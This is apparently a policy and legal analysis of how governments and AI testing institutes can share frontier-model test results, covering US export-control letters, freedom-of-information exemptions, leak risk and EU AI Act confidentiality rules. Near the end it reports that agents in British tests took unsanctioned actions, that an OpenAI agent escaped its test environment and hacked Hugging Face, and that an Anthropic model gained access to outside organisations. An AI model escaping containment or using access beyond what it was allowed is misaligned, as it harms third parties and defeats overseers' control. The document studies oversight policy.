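On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export, and takes effect without public consultation. Commerce had mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter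 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer reports. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter cited two legal grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
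- A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations. The letter did not exempt Fable.

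On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also offered US agencies broader early access to future models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreign partners in Glasswing access to Mythos, but they still had to wait while it coordinated with the government.

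### Which foreign governments lost access

A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order therefore came too late to interrupt that testing. It is not publicly known whether AISI still had access on 12 June and then lost it. The letter's wording covered such access, and the minister told peers that the models were unavailable worldwide.

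Britain asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The June 26 exemption does not seem to have helped AISI either, if Anthropic's description of the recipients is complete. AISI most likely could not use the two models for at least part of June. It had access to Mythos 5 again by July, when its agents took the unsanctioned actions it later reported.

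AISI may have kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* explains that some of the roughly 200 organisations using it could continue. The two that confirmed this, Cisco and Dragos, are American companies. Anthropic did not explain how it chose which organisations kept access, and there is no report on whether AISI was one of them.

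The best-documented loss was that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Landauro's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says* (2026) reports that, before the order, the two had arranged to meet in San Francisco on 18 June at Anthropic's invitation. Shortly afterwards, ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had expected. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, though ENISA seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a working login.

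The EU raised the matter with the White House. The Next Web reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use. None of these accounts mentions the Commission's AI Office.

Other governments have drawn lessons from the episode. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to the most advanced models. It plans to use models from several providers. Using several providers is a reasonable way to keep public services running, but it doesn't help an institute that needs to examine one particular model.

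### Was the June order lawful?

The main objection is that remote use of a model is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if the foreigners receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, but the bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

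The order was also much broader than its legal grounds. The military intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but the letter barred British civil servants as well as Russian officers. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice steps for the interim controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

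Commerce's best argument is that distillation, which trains an imitation on a model's answers, may eventually capture much of the technology. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos and might copy it this way. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code, the form it runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make access a release. The comparison is less helpful for a tester in London, because sending object code abroad is still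 an export, but that tester doesn't receive even the object code. AISI also works under an agreement with the developer and has no evident reason to build an imitation, so the distillation argument is weaker for AISI than for anonymous customers.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's output could itself count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This avoids the dispute over access, because the output clearly crosses the border. Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help to build. The theory doesn't justify the June order, but it could matter for government testers, who deliberately try to obtain the most dangerous answers.

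A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

Under existing law, the stronger argument is that remote testing is not an export. But a developer that receives such a letter is likely to obey it first, as Anthropic did. Kessler also told Congress that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. The government can also block access without a letter, as it did in September when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

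### Exceptions for allies

The export regulations have an exception for "cooperating governments" that lets companies send many controlled items to the agencies of friendly national governments for official use. Britain, Canada and Japan qualify, but Kenya does not. The European Commission probably doesn't either, because it is not a national government. If BIS put a type of AI model on the control list, this exception could let AISI test such models without a licence, though it excludes many of the most sensitive items.

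The exception would not have helped in June, because the military intelligence rule allows only the parts of it that serve the US government's own staff and agencies. Anthropic would have needed a licence for AISI, or a further letter exempting it.

The AUKUS partnership, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, has a similar limit. In April 2024, Commerce removed most of the control list's licence requirements for Australia and Britain, which it now treats almost the same as Canada. It kept the requirements that depend on who will use an item and for what, including the military intelligence rule. The State Department later created a separate AUKUS exemption for military technology, but it applies only between approved users and to items on the munitions list. It would not normally cover testing a commercial model.

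These exceptions would therefore help if the United States adopted a general rule on AI models, but they would be of little use against another letter like the one in June. To protect allied testing from such a letter, Commerce would have to write the exemption into it. Commerce could follow the format of the 26 June annex and list AISI alongside the American organisations named there.

### When a written result is controlled

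A score or a one-sentence warning is very unlikely to be controlled technology, since nobody could use it to build anything. Export controls also generally don't cover published information, so they would not stop a government from forwarding a report that AISI had already put on its website.

Transcripts are more difficult. The American control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences, and a transcript of a successful attack might contain some. But the entry does not apply to information shared to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. A transcript sent to Canada's network defenders could therefore be exempt. If it went to researchers who only wanted to repeat the test, it might not be, although a separate exception for cybersecurity items would cover most friendly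 countries. A transcript with instructions for producing anthrax would be more restricted, because technology for making dangerous pathogens has no comparable exemption for warnings.

American law can also apply after the material has left the United States. If AISI received controlled technology from a developer, sending it to Japan would be a "re-export" and might need an American licence. Showing it to an AISI employee of another nationality could count as a "deemed re-export". AISI's own description of its simulated network would normally be British information. The status of the model's answers is less certain, since they may come from American servers, and under Rozenshtein's theory some of them might be American technology.

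### British and EU rules on sending material onward

Britain's own export controls are mainly in the Export Control Order 2008 and a regulation it kept from its time in the EU. They cover listed technology that someone sends abroad by email or makes available online. The British list has much the same entry for intrusion software as the American one, with the same exemption for reporting vulnerabilities, because both countries follow an international agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement. Up to its 2025 updates, the British list had no entry for model weights as such. Officials can also require a licence for unlisted technology if they suspect it will contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

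General licences allow exporters to send most listed dual-use technology to Canada, Japan and EU countries without a separate application. Sending it to Kenya would usually require an individual licence. These rules may not bind AISI, because it is part of the Crown, and British statutes bind the Crown only if they provide for it expressly or by clear implication. A private contractor working for AISI would not have this immunity.

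The EU's equivalent is its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which also covers electronic transfers of listed technology to countries outside the EU. Up to the 2025 updates, it had no specific entry for model weights. A general authorisation covers most listed items going to Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not Kenya. National authorities issue individual licences, and the regulation seems to have no special provision for the Commission to pass on test results. The AI Office would probably have to ask a member state's authorities before sending controlled material to Kenya.

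### Weights, remote access and a written report

If the developer in the example case gave AISI a copy of the model's weights, it would be exporting technology. The United States does not currently enforce a licence requirement specific to weights, but it could impose one by letter. Sending the copy on to Canada or Japan would be a re-export, so AISI would need to check with the US government whether this was allowed, as well as get the developer's consent.

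**Remote access.** Giving AISI or Japan's institute a login is probably not an export, so neither needs a licence unless Commerce sends another letter. But AISI's finding could prompt such a letter. In June, the US government acted within days of learning that Fable could help with cyberattacks, and it has published no standard for which test results lead to restrictions. If AISI reported its finding to CAISI ten days before release, AISI might lose access before it could repeat the test. It should therefore save complete logs during testing.

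AISI can send the one-sentence warning and the score to all four partners in a written report without an export licence from anyone. It can probably send the transcripts too, if they go to the people responsible for fixing the weaknesses and contain none of the developer's controlled technology. The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities depends on the purpose of the exchange rather than the country, so Kenya's network defenders could receive a transcript that researchers in Kenya might need a licence to see.

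## Can confidential test results be forced or leaked into the open?

If AISI sends Canada a written finding, members of the public can ask for it under Canadian law as well as British law. Most members of the network have a freedom-of-information law, which gives people a right to see government documents unless an exemption applies. These laws generally cover everything a government body holds, including documents from abroad. An agreement between two governments cannot exclude a document from these laws, although a promise of confidentiality helps the recipient show that an exemption applies.

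Each additional government that holds a report gives requesters another chance to obtain it. Britain, the United States and Australia accept freedom of information requests from people anywhere in the world, so a journalist in Berlin could ask all three for the same report and publish whatever the most open of them released. A government that received the report from another will normally consult the sender, but it usually makes the final decision itself, and its own courts can overrule it.

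Freedom of information requests are too slow to reveal much before a model's release. British and American officials normally have 20 working days to answer, but many take far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the American backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer simple requests. In the example case, the model would almost certainly be on sale before anyone obtained AISI's finding this way, and by then the score would have lost much of its commercial sensitivity. Disclosure laws are a bigger threat to material that stays sensitive for longer, such as unfixed vulnerabilities and private test questions.

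### The main exemptions

Some exemptions apply automatically once a document falls within them. Others also require officials to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

| Law | What the exemption protects | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Exemption 1 | Classified information | No |
| US, Exemption 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | No |
| US, Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | No |
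| UK, section 23 | Information from or about security bodies such as GCHQ | No |
| UK, section 24 | National security | Yes |
| UK, section 27 | International relations, and confidential information from other states | Yes |
| UK, section 41 | Information whose release would be a breach of confidence | No separate test, but the public interest can defeat the underlying claim |
| UK, section 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
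| EU, Article 4(1) | Public security and international relations | No |
| EU, Article 4(2) | Commercial interests, inspections and investigations | Yes |
| Australia, section 33 | National security, and information that foreign governments gave in confidence | No |
| Australia, section 47G | Business information | Yes |

**United States.** The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) explains that Exemption 1 follows the classification rules in Executive Order 13526. Those rules can protect British material that Britain never classified, because they let American officials classify information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. Unauthorised disclosure of such information is presumed to damage national security. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision.

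Exemption 4 became broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much each shop received in food stamps. Many courts had required proof that disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's private description of its safeguards would easily qualify.

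CAISI's own test results are less protected from disclosure, because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the US government. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of its emergency loans, because it had generated those details itself. By the same reasoning, CAISI's score for a model might fall outside the exemption unless it revealed something the developer had supplied.

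Another statute could fill that gap through Exemption 3. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted. The exemption covers secret nuclear weapons data, and it might cover CAISI's results if the law on joint research agreements applies to its testing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects certain cyber threat information that companies share with the government, but the Act is temporary. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then survived on short extensions, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by an American non-profit. Information that companies share while the Act is in force stays protected after it lapses.

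**Britain.** The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the AI Security Institute (AISI) because it is part of a government department. Its page on the government website now lists it under the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT, so new requests should go to the Cabinet Office.

If CAISI sent AISI a report in confidence, Britain could withhold it under section 27 without showing that disclosure would cause harm, but would still have to weigh the public interest. Section 41 covers confidential information from any outside source, including a developer to which officials owe a duty of confidence. It does not cover results that AISI generates entirely by itself, so AISI would probably withhold those under the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, both of which require a public-interest test. If GCHQ supplied part of the report, section 23 would protect that part without a public-interest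 test.

**The European Commission.** The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents access to documents the Commission holds, including those it receives from others. A member state can ask the Commission not to release that state's documents without its agreement, but Britain lost this right when it left the EU. The Commission must still consult Britain unless it is clear whether a document should be released, but the Commission makes the decision, which the EU's courts can review. It needs Britain's consent only to release documents that qualify as classified under the EU's rules, at the equivalent of CONFIDENTIAL or above. AISI's unclassified finding would not qualify, so the Commission would have to rely on an exemption such as public security to withhold it.

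Australia can withhold information that a foreign government gave it in confidence without applying a public-interest test, so in this respect its law protects British findings better than British law protects Australian ones. Canada's law is stricter, requiring officials to withhold such information unless the foreign government consents to its release or has published it. Kenya's law protects foreign governments' information that affects national security, but a court can order its release in the public interest.

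Most of these protections depend on whether the sender expected confidentiality. The network's founding texts don't establish that expectation, so AISI should state in every message that it is sharing the information in confidence. That statement does not guarantee secrecy, but it makes most of the relevant exemptions easier to use.

### Requests in Britain and Australia

There seems to be no published ruling on a request for AISI's test results. Perhaps nobody has taken a refusal to the regulator, and departments don't publish every response. DSIT's handling of other requests is therefore only a rough guide to how a request for test results would turn out.

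The department has been open about spending but more protective of its dealings with companies. DSIT's *FOI2024-00383* (2024) records that it disclosed the cost of the 2023 AI Safety Summit 18 days after someone asked. When asked about ministerial meetings on an £8 billion investment by Amazon's cloud business, DSIT released some information and withheld the rest. The ICO accepted its commercial-interests argument in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025).

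Requesters who persist sometimes get more information. In another case, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), DSIT had cited national security to refuse information about the 2024 general election. It released some of that information after the ICO began investigating, but the ICO then rejected the complaint about the national security exemption.

The British ruling closest to AI testing concerns the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum applications. The Home Office refused a request for the evaluation, and the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal, partly because the information was confidential under section 41. That section covers only information obtained from outside the public authority, so at least some of the information must have come from outside the department.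 A request for a developer's documents held by AISI would probably also fail.

Tribunals can be more sympathetic to requesters. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* describes a case in which HMRC, the tax authority, refused to confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI. Taxpayers had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning. The tribunal thought that accountability and public trust outweighed the speculative harm HMRC feared, and gave HMRC 35 working days to confirm whether it held the information. If it did, it had to release it or issue a fresh refusal. The argument from accountability and public trust may be weaker for AISI, which tests companies' products rather than using AI to decide what people owe.

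British ministers have also avoided saying which models AISI tests. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to Hansard, the AI minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. In June, another minister was more open about the testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Statements like the one in June make it harder to argue later that the mere existence of a test is secret.

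Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released an email from OpenAI even though it was marked "commercially confidential". The email gave advance notice that OpenAI would open an Australian office, and the planned announcement date had passed, so the release probably did little harm. Another release from the department discusses how AI could help someone build a biological weapon, but it draws on published research and contains no sign of confidential findings from an ally.

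### The American refusal

The best-documented records request anywhere concerns the White House's framework for testing models before release. Protect Democracy (2026) sent requests to four agencies on 7 August, asking them to list and justify anything they withheld, and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes an early response of 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly".

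The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October, during the lawsuit, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a formal freedom-of-information letter refusing to release any of the 30 records it had found. An accompanying index gave the legal grounds for withholding each record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) had found no court ruling on those grounds by early November.

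The records amounted to 60 pages:

- The framework itself was seven pages long. The government cited national security, the 2015 cybersecurity law and Exemption 5, which covers legal advice, internal deliberations and presidential communications.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, was the only record it identified on the framework's legal basis. It withheld the draft under Exemption 5.
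- The other 28 records were messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before release. The government argued that these names came from confidential customer lists.

The national security claim is surprising because Exemption 1 applies only to classified information. In August, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something. According to Protect Democracy, the executive order called for secrecy only for the method of measuring models' abilities. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may have contained classified passages from the start.

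Protect Democracy did not ask for test results, so the refusal reveals little about how the government would treat a request for them. But it does keep the rules for sharing results secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the framework is supposed to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure, and that American allies were waiting to see it. The White House also will not say whether any foreign government is a trusted partner, so Japan can't tell from public records whether another ally has early access that it lacks.

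A second request came from Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes him arguing that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret. A finished policy would not normally count as internal deliberation, but the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so a judge may have to decide whether it covers this one.

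### Leaks and hacking

An exemption does not protect confidential material from theft, carelessness or an official who wants to make it public. In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published details of more than 9,000 officers and staff in a spreadsheet it released in answer to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. That year, prosecutors charged Jack Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard, with leaking classified documents on the chat service Discord. He had clearance to see the documents, some of which described allies' affairs. Hackers can also steal material, as they did from the EU's medicines agency in 2020.

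A simple calculation shows how the danger can grow with sharing. Suppose that each government holding a finding has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, and that one government's leak makes another's no more or less likely. The figure of 2% is invented. The chance that two governments both keep the secret is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. For *n* holders, it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

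| Governments holding the finding | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 (Britain and its four partners in the example case) | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |

The risks are unlikely to be independent. If all ten governments stored the finding on the same online platform, a single hack could expose every copy. If such a hack were the only way the finding could leak, the total risk would be 2%, not 18%. But sharing can also raise each holder's risk. It creates more messages for spies to intercept, and an official may leak more readily when investigators have ten governments to suspect.

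Some holders would also be less secure than others. If nine governments each had a 0.5% risk of a leak and the tenth had a 10% risk, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. Leaving out the tenth would reduce it to about 4%, while leaving out one of the others would hardly change it. Britain should consider how well each recipient protects its documents, as well as how many recipients there are. A large, wealthy government is not necessarily the safest, since it may give more people access and attract more determined spies.

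How long the material stays sensitive matters just as much. In the example case, AISI's score needs to stay secret mainly for the ten days before release. If the 2% risk were spread evenly over the year, the chance that any of the five governments leaked the score in those ten days would be about 0.3%. The real figure could be higher, because people talk most about new findings. Transcripts containing a working attack would need protection until the developer and its customers had fixed the weaknesses, which might take months.

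Security measures can reduce these risks. Protect Democracy cites press reports of an American review in which the model stays in a high-security environment and officials log access to it. Logs help investigators trace a leak, which may deter insiders, but logging cannot retrieve a transcript someone has already copied.

### Should governments publish the results?

Critics of secrecy mainly want accountability. Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release models, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Published results would let the public judge whether officials had ignored a serious danger or delayed a product for political reasons, and would let independent researchers find mistakes in the tests.

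Americans have fewer official findings to examine than a year ago because CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Publishing results also warns people governments might otherwise overlook. A Kenyan bank, for example, could read a public report the day it appeared, without Britain having to decide whether Kenya's government was a suitable recipient.

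Security officials can reply that a detailed report also helps attackers, who may act on it before a hospital can fix its computers. Developers also worry about competitors. If every test led to publication, they might stop offering early access where testing is voluntary, and there would then be no results to publish. Even Senator Budd's office, in its letter favouring publication, accepts that adversaries might steal American technology.

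These objections are strongest for transcripts, private test questions and unfixed vulnerabilities, and much weaker for the rules of a testing programme. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none "to hide how the program works". Officials have defended the framework's secrecy partly because it is still changing, but a government can publish a document and revise it later. If the rules on confidentiality were published, allies would also know what they could expect to receive.

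Findings can become public in stages. The AI Security Institute already publishes general trends, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public overview based on two years of testing. Combined results help the public follow AI's progress without exposing each unreleased product, but a bank can't use them to identify which new model to worry about. A short summary for each model would be more useful for that.

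In the example case, AISI could publish such a summary on the day of release, stating that the model can complete an attack on a simulated company network. It could add the score and an outline of the method once the developer had fixed the fixable weaknesses. It could keep the test network private for testing the next model. If the developer objected to the summary, it should have to explain what harm the summary would cause beyond embarrassment.

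## What do EU secrecy and data protection rules allow?

If AISI sends its finding to the European Commission, EU law requires the Commission to keep it confidential. But the Commission also regulates the developer, so it could act on what it learns. The Commission may share its own confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement, and no published arrangement seems to cover tests of AI models. Data protection law is a smaller obstacle, because most findings can be shared without identifying anyone.

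### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, it gained powers to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

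The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to give the AI Office some information. Most of them have also signed the code of practice, which adds detail and deadlines.

| What the developer provides | Source | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it has, or will have, one of the most advanced models | Act | Within two weeks of knowing |
| Its general plan for assessing and reducing serious risks | Code | Soon after completing the plan |
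| A report on each model's tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers it safe to release | Code | Normally by the day of release |
| Reports of serious incidents | Act and code | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Technical documentation | Act | On request |
| Access to the model | Act | When the Commission requests it |

The report on each model should include the findings of independent outside testers where confidentiality allows. In the example case, the developer might therefore tell the Commission about the simulated attack even if Britain had told it nothing, but probably not before the release.

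If documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model weights, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

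These powers may not cover pre-deployment testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no right to examine its model ten days before release. The Commission could answer that the duty to give notice can arise before release, so the Act must apply to some unreleased models. No court has settled the point.

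The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access to models by agreement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office had just over 40 people in its safety unit shortly before the new powers took effect. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, so its findings would be useful to the Commission even though the Commission has far greater legal powers.

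### How the Commission must protect a secret

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires confidentiality from everyone who helps apply the Act, including Commission officials, national authorities and outside experts. They must protect trade secrets, source code, national security and their own investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties would apply if the Commission received AISI's finding while helping to apply the Act.

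However, Article 78 does not let Britain control where the finding goes within the EU. The Commission may pass confidential information to national authorities, which have the same duty to protect it. Before disclosing the information, an authority must sometimes consult the national authority that supplied it, but does not need its consent. This duty to consult seems to cover only AI systems used in policing, border control and asylum, and it does not apply when the information came from an authority outside the EU. Unless Britain obtained a separate promise, it should assume that authorities in all 27 member states might see what it sends.

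Outside experts might also see this information, because the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate models on its behalf. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including British, American, Canadian and Chinese nationals. They serve in a personal capacity and have signed confidentiality declarations. Membership does not automatically give access to test results, but a government that restricts its reports by nationality would want to know whom the Commission had appointed.

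### When the Commission may tell a foreign government

Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Even when an exchange meets these conditions, the Commission may choose not to share.

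The EU's closest such arrangement for AI is with Singapore. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) describes an agreement on information exchange, joint testing and tool development. The article does not mention protection for confidential information, and *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, presents the goal as advancing research. Britain's 2021 security agreement with the EU covers only classified information, so it would not protect a developer's ordinary trade secrets. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggested a memorandum between AISI and the AI Office as a first step towards making their test results compatible, but the two bodies have apparently not published one.

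Even with an arrangement, AISI might not qualify as a recipient. The Act does not define "regulatory authority", but the term usually means a body that makes or enforces rules. AISI does neither, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that, unlike the AI Office, it does not investigate breaches of the law. CAISI is part of NIST, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. On a literal reading, neither AISI nor CAISI could receive confidential information under this provision.

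The wording of a similar EU law supports that reading. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, allows exchanges with "relevant authorities" of other countries, according to Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality*. Legislators could have used the same broad term in the AI Act. But the EU's 2017 medical devices regulation also refers to "regulatory authorities", and the AI Act's drafters may have copied the phrase without thinking about AI institutes. A court that gave more weight to the rule's purpose might accept any public body that helps oversee AI and can keep information confidential, but the Commission would take a legal risk by relying on that.

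An arrangement could avoid the problem by naming a British regulator as the recipient and letting that regulator consult AISI. If Parliament gave AISI legal powers over developers, AISI would have a much better claim to be a regulator itself.

Without an arrangement, the Commission could ask the developer for permission to share its information. It could also send a warning that contains no confidential information. Article 78 does not affect any existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. This suggests that legislators did not want confidentiality to block safety warnings, but it probably does not let the Commission send AISI a developer's documents.

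Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, which is much less risky for a company. A similar distinction would help with foreign institutes, since telling AISI in confidence is also much less risky than publishing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, hopes that EU enforcement will produce information other regulators can use. Under the present rules, those regulators can count on receiving only what the Commission publishes.

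### Could the Commission use AISI's findings against a developer?

If AISI told the Commission about a dangerous ability and the Commission fined the developer, the developer might offer AISI less access next time. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before a full investigation, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

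Britain could ask the Commission not to use the finding as evidence, but this would only partly protect the developer. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's top court ruled that national competition authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open their own cases. By analogy, the Commission could keep AISI's report out of its case but still use it to decide what to ask the developer about the same ability.

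If the European Commission did use the report, AISI's methods might be exposed. The Commission's procedural rules generally keep its correspondence with other authorities out of the file that an accused developer can see, but they let it disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts might then read AISI's private test questions. They would have to promise not to show the questions to the developer, but AISI would have lost control of them.

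The inquiries of autumn 2026 make these concerns more immediate. That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

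AISI's logs of the unsanctioned actions in its July tests are probably relevant, because the agents used both companies' models. If AISI sent them to the Commission now, it could help build a case against two developers it depends on. The Commission may hear about AISI's work anyway. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Commission's requests to developers covered external evaluation, so a developer that replied in full might describe tests by AISI or CAISI.

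The companies may still avoid penalties, because the incidents happened during testing and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. If the Commission decides it does, a British finding about an unreleased model would be more useful as evidence, and developers would have more reason to object to Britain sharing it.

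There seems to be no public case of a government withholding a finding from the Commission for fear of enforcement. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that AISI and the AI Office keep their most sensitive pre-deployment tests separate, but mainly because a secret is easier to steal when more people hold it. The US government may object more strongly to sharing. It increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to The Next Web, and is unlikely to welcome an American test result that leads to a European fine on an American company.

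If Britain shared the information with ENISA, it would still need a promise about how the Commission could use it. ENISA cannot fine AI developers itself, but it supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

The Commission's powers are also a good reason to tell it. In the example case, it is probably the only one of the four partners that could force the developer to fix or delay the model. Britain could send the Commission the one-sentence warning and let it get the details from the developer, which would keep AISI's methods out of the Commission's file. The developer might still resent the warning but would have less reason to accuse AISI of collecting evidence for a regulator.

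### Personal data in test records

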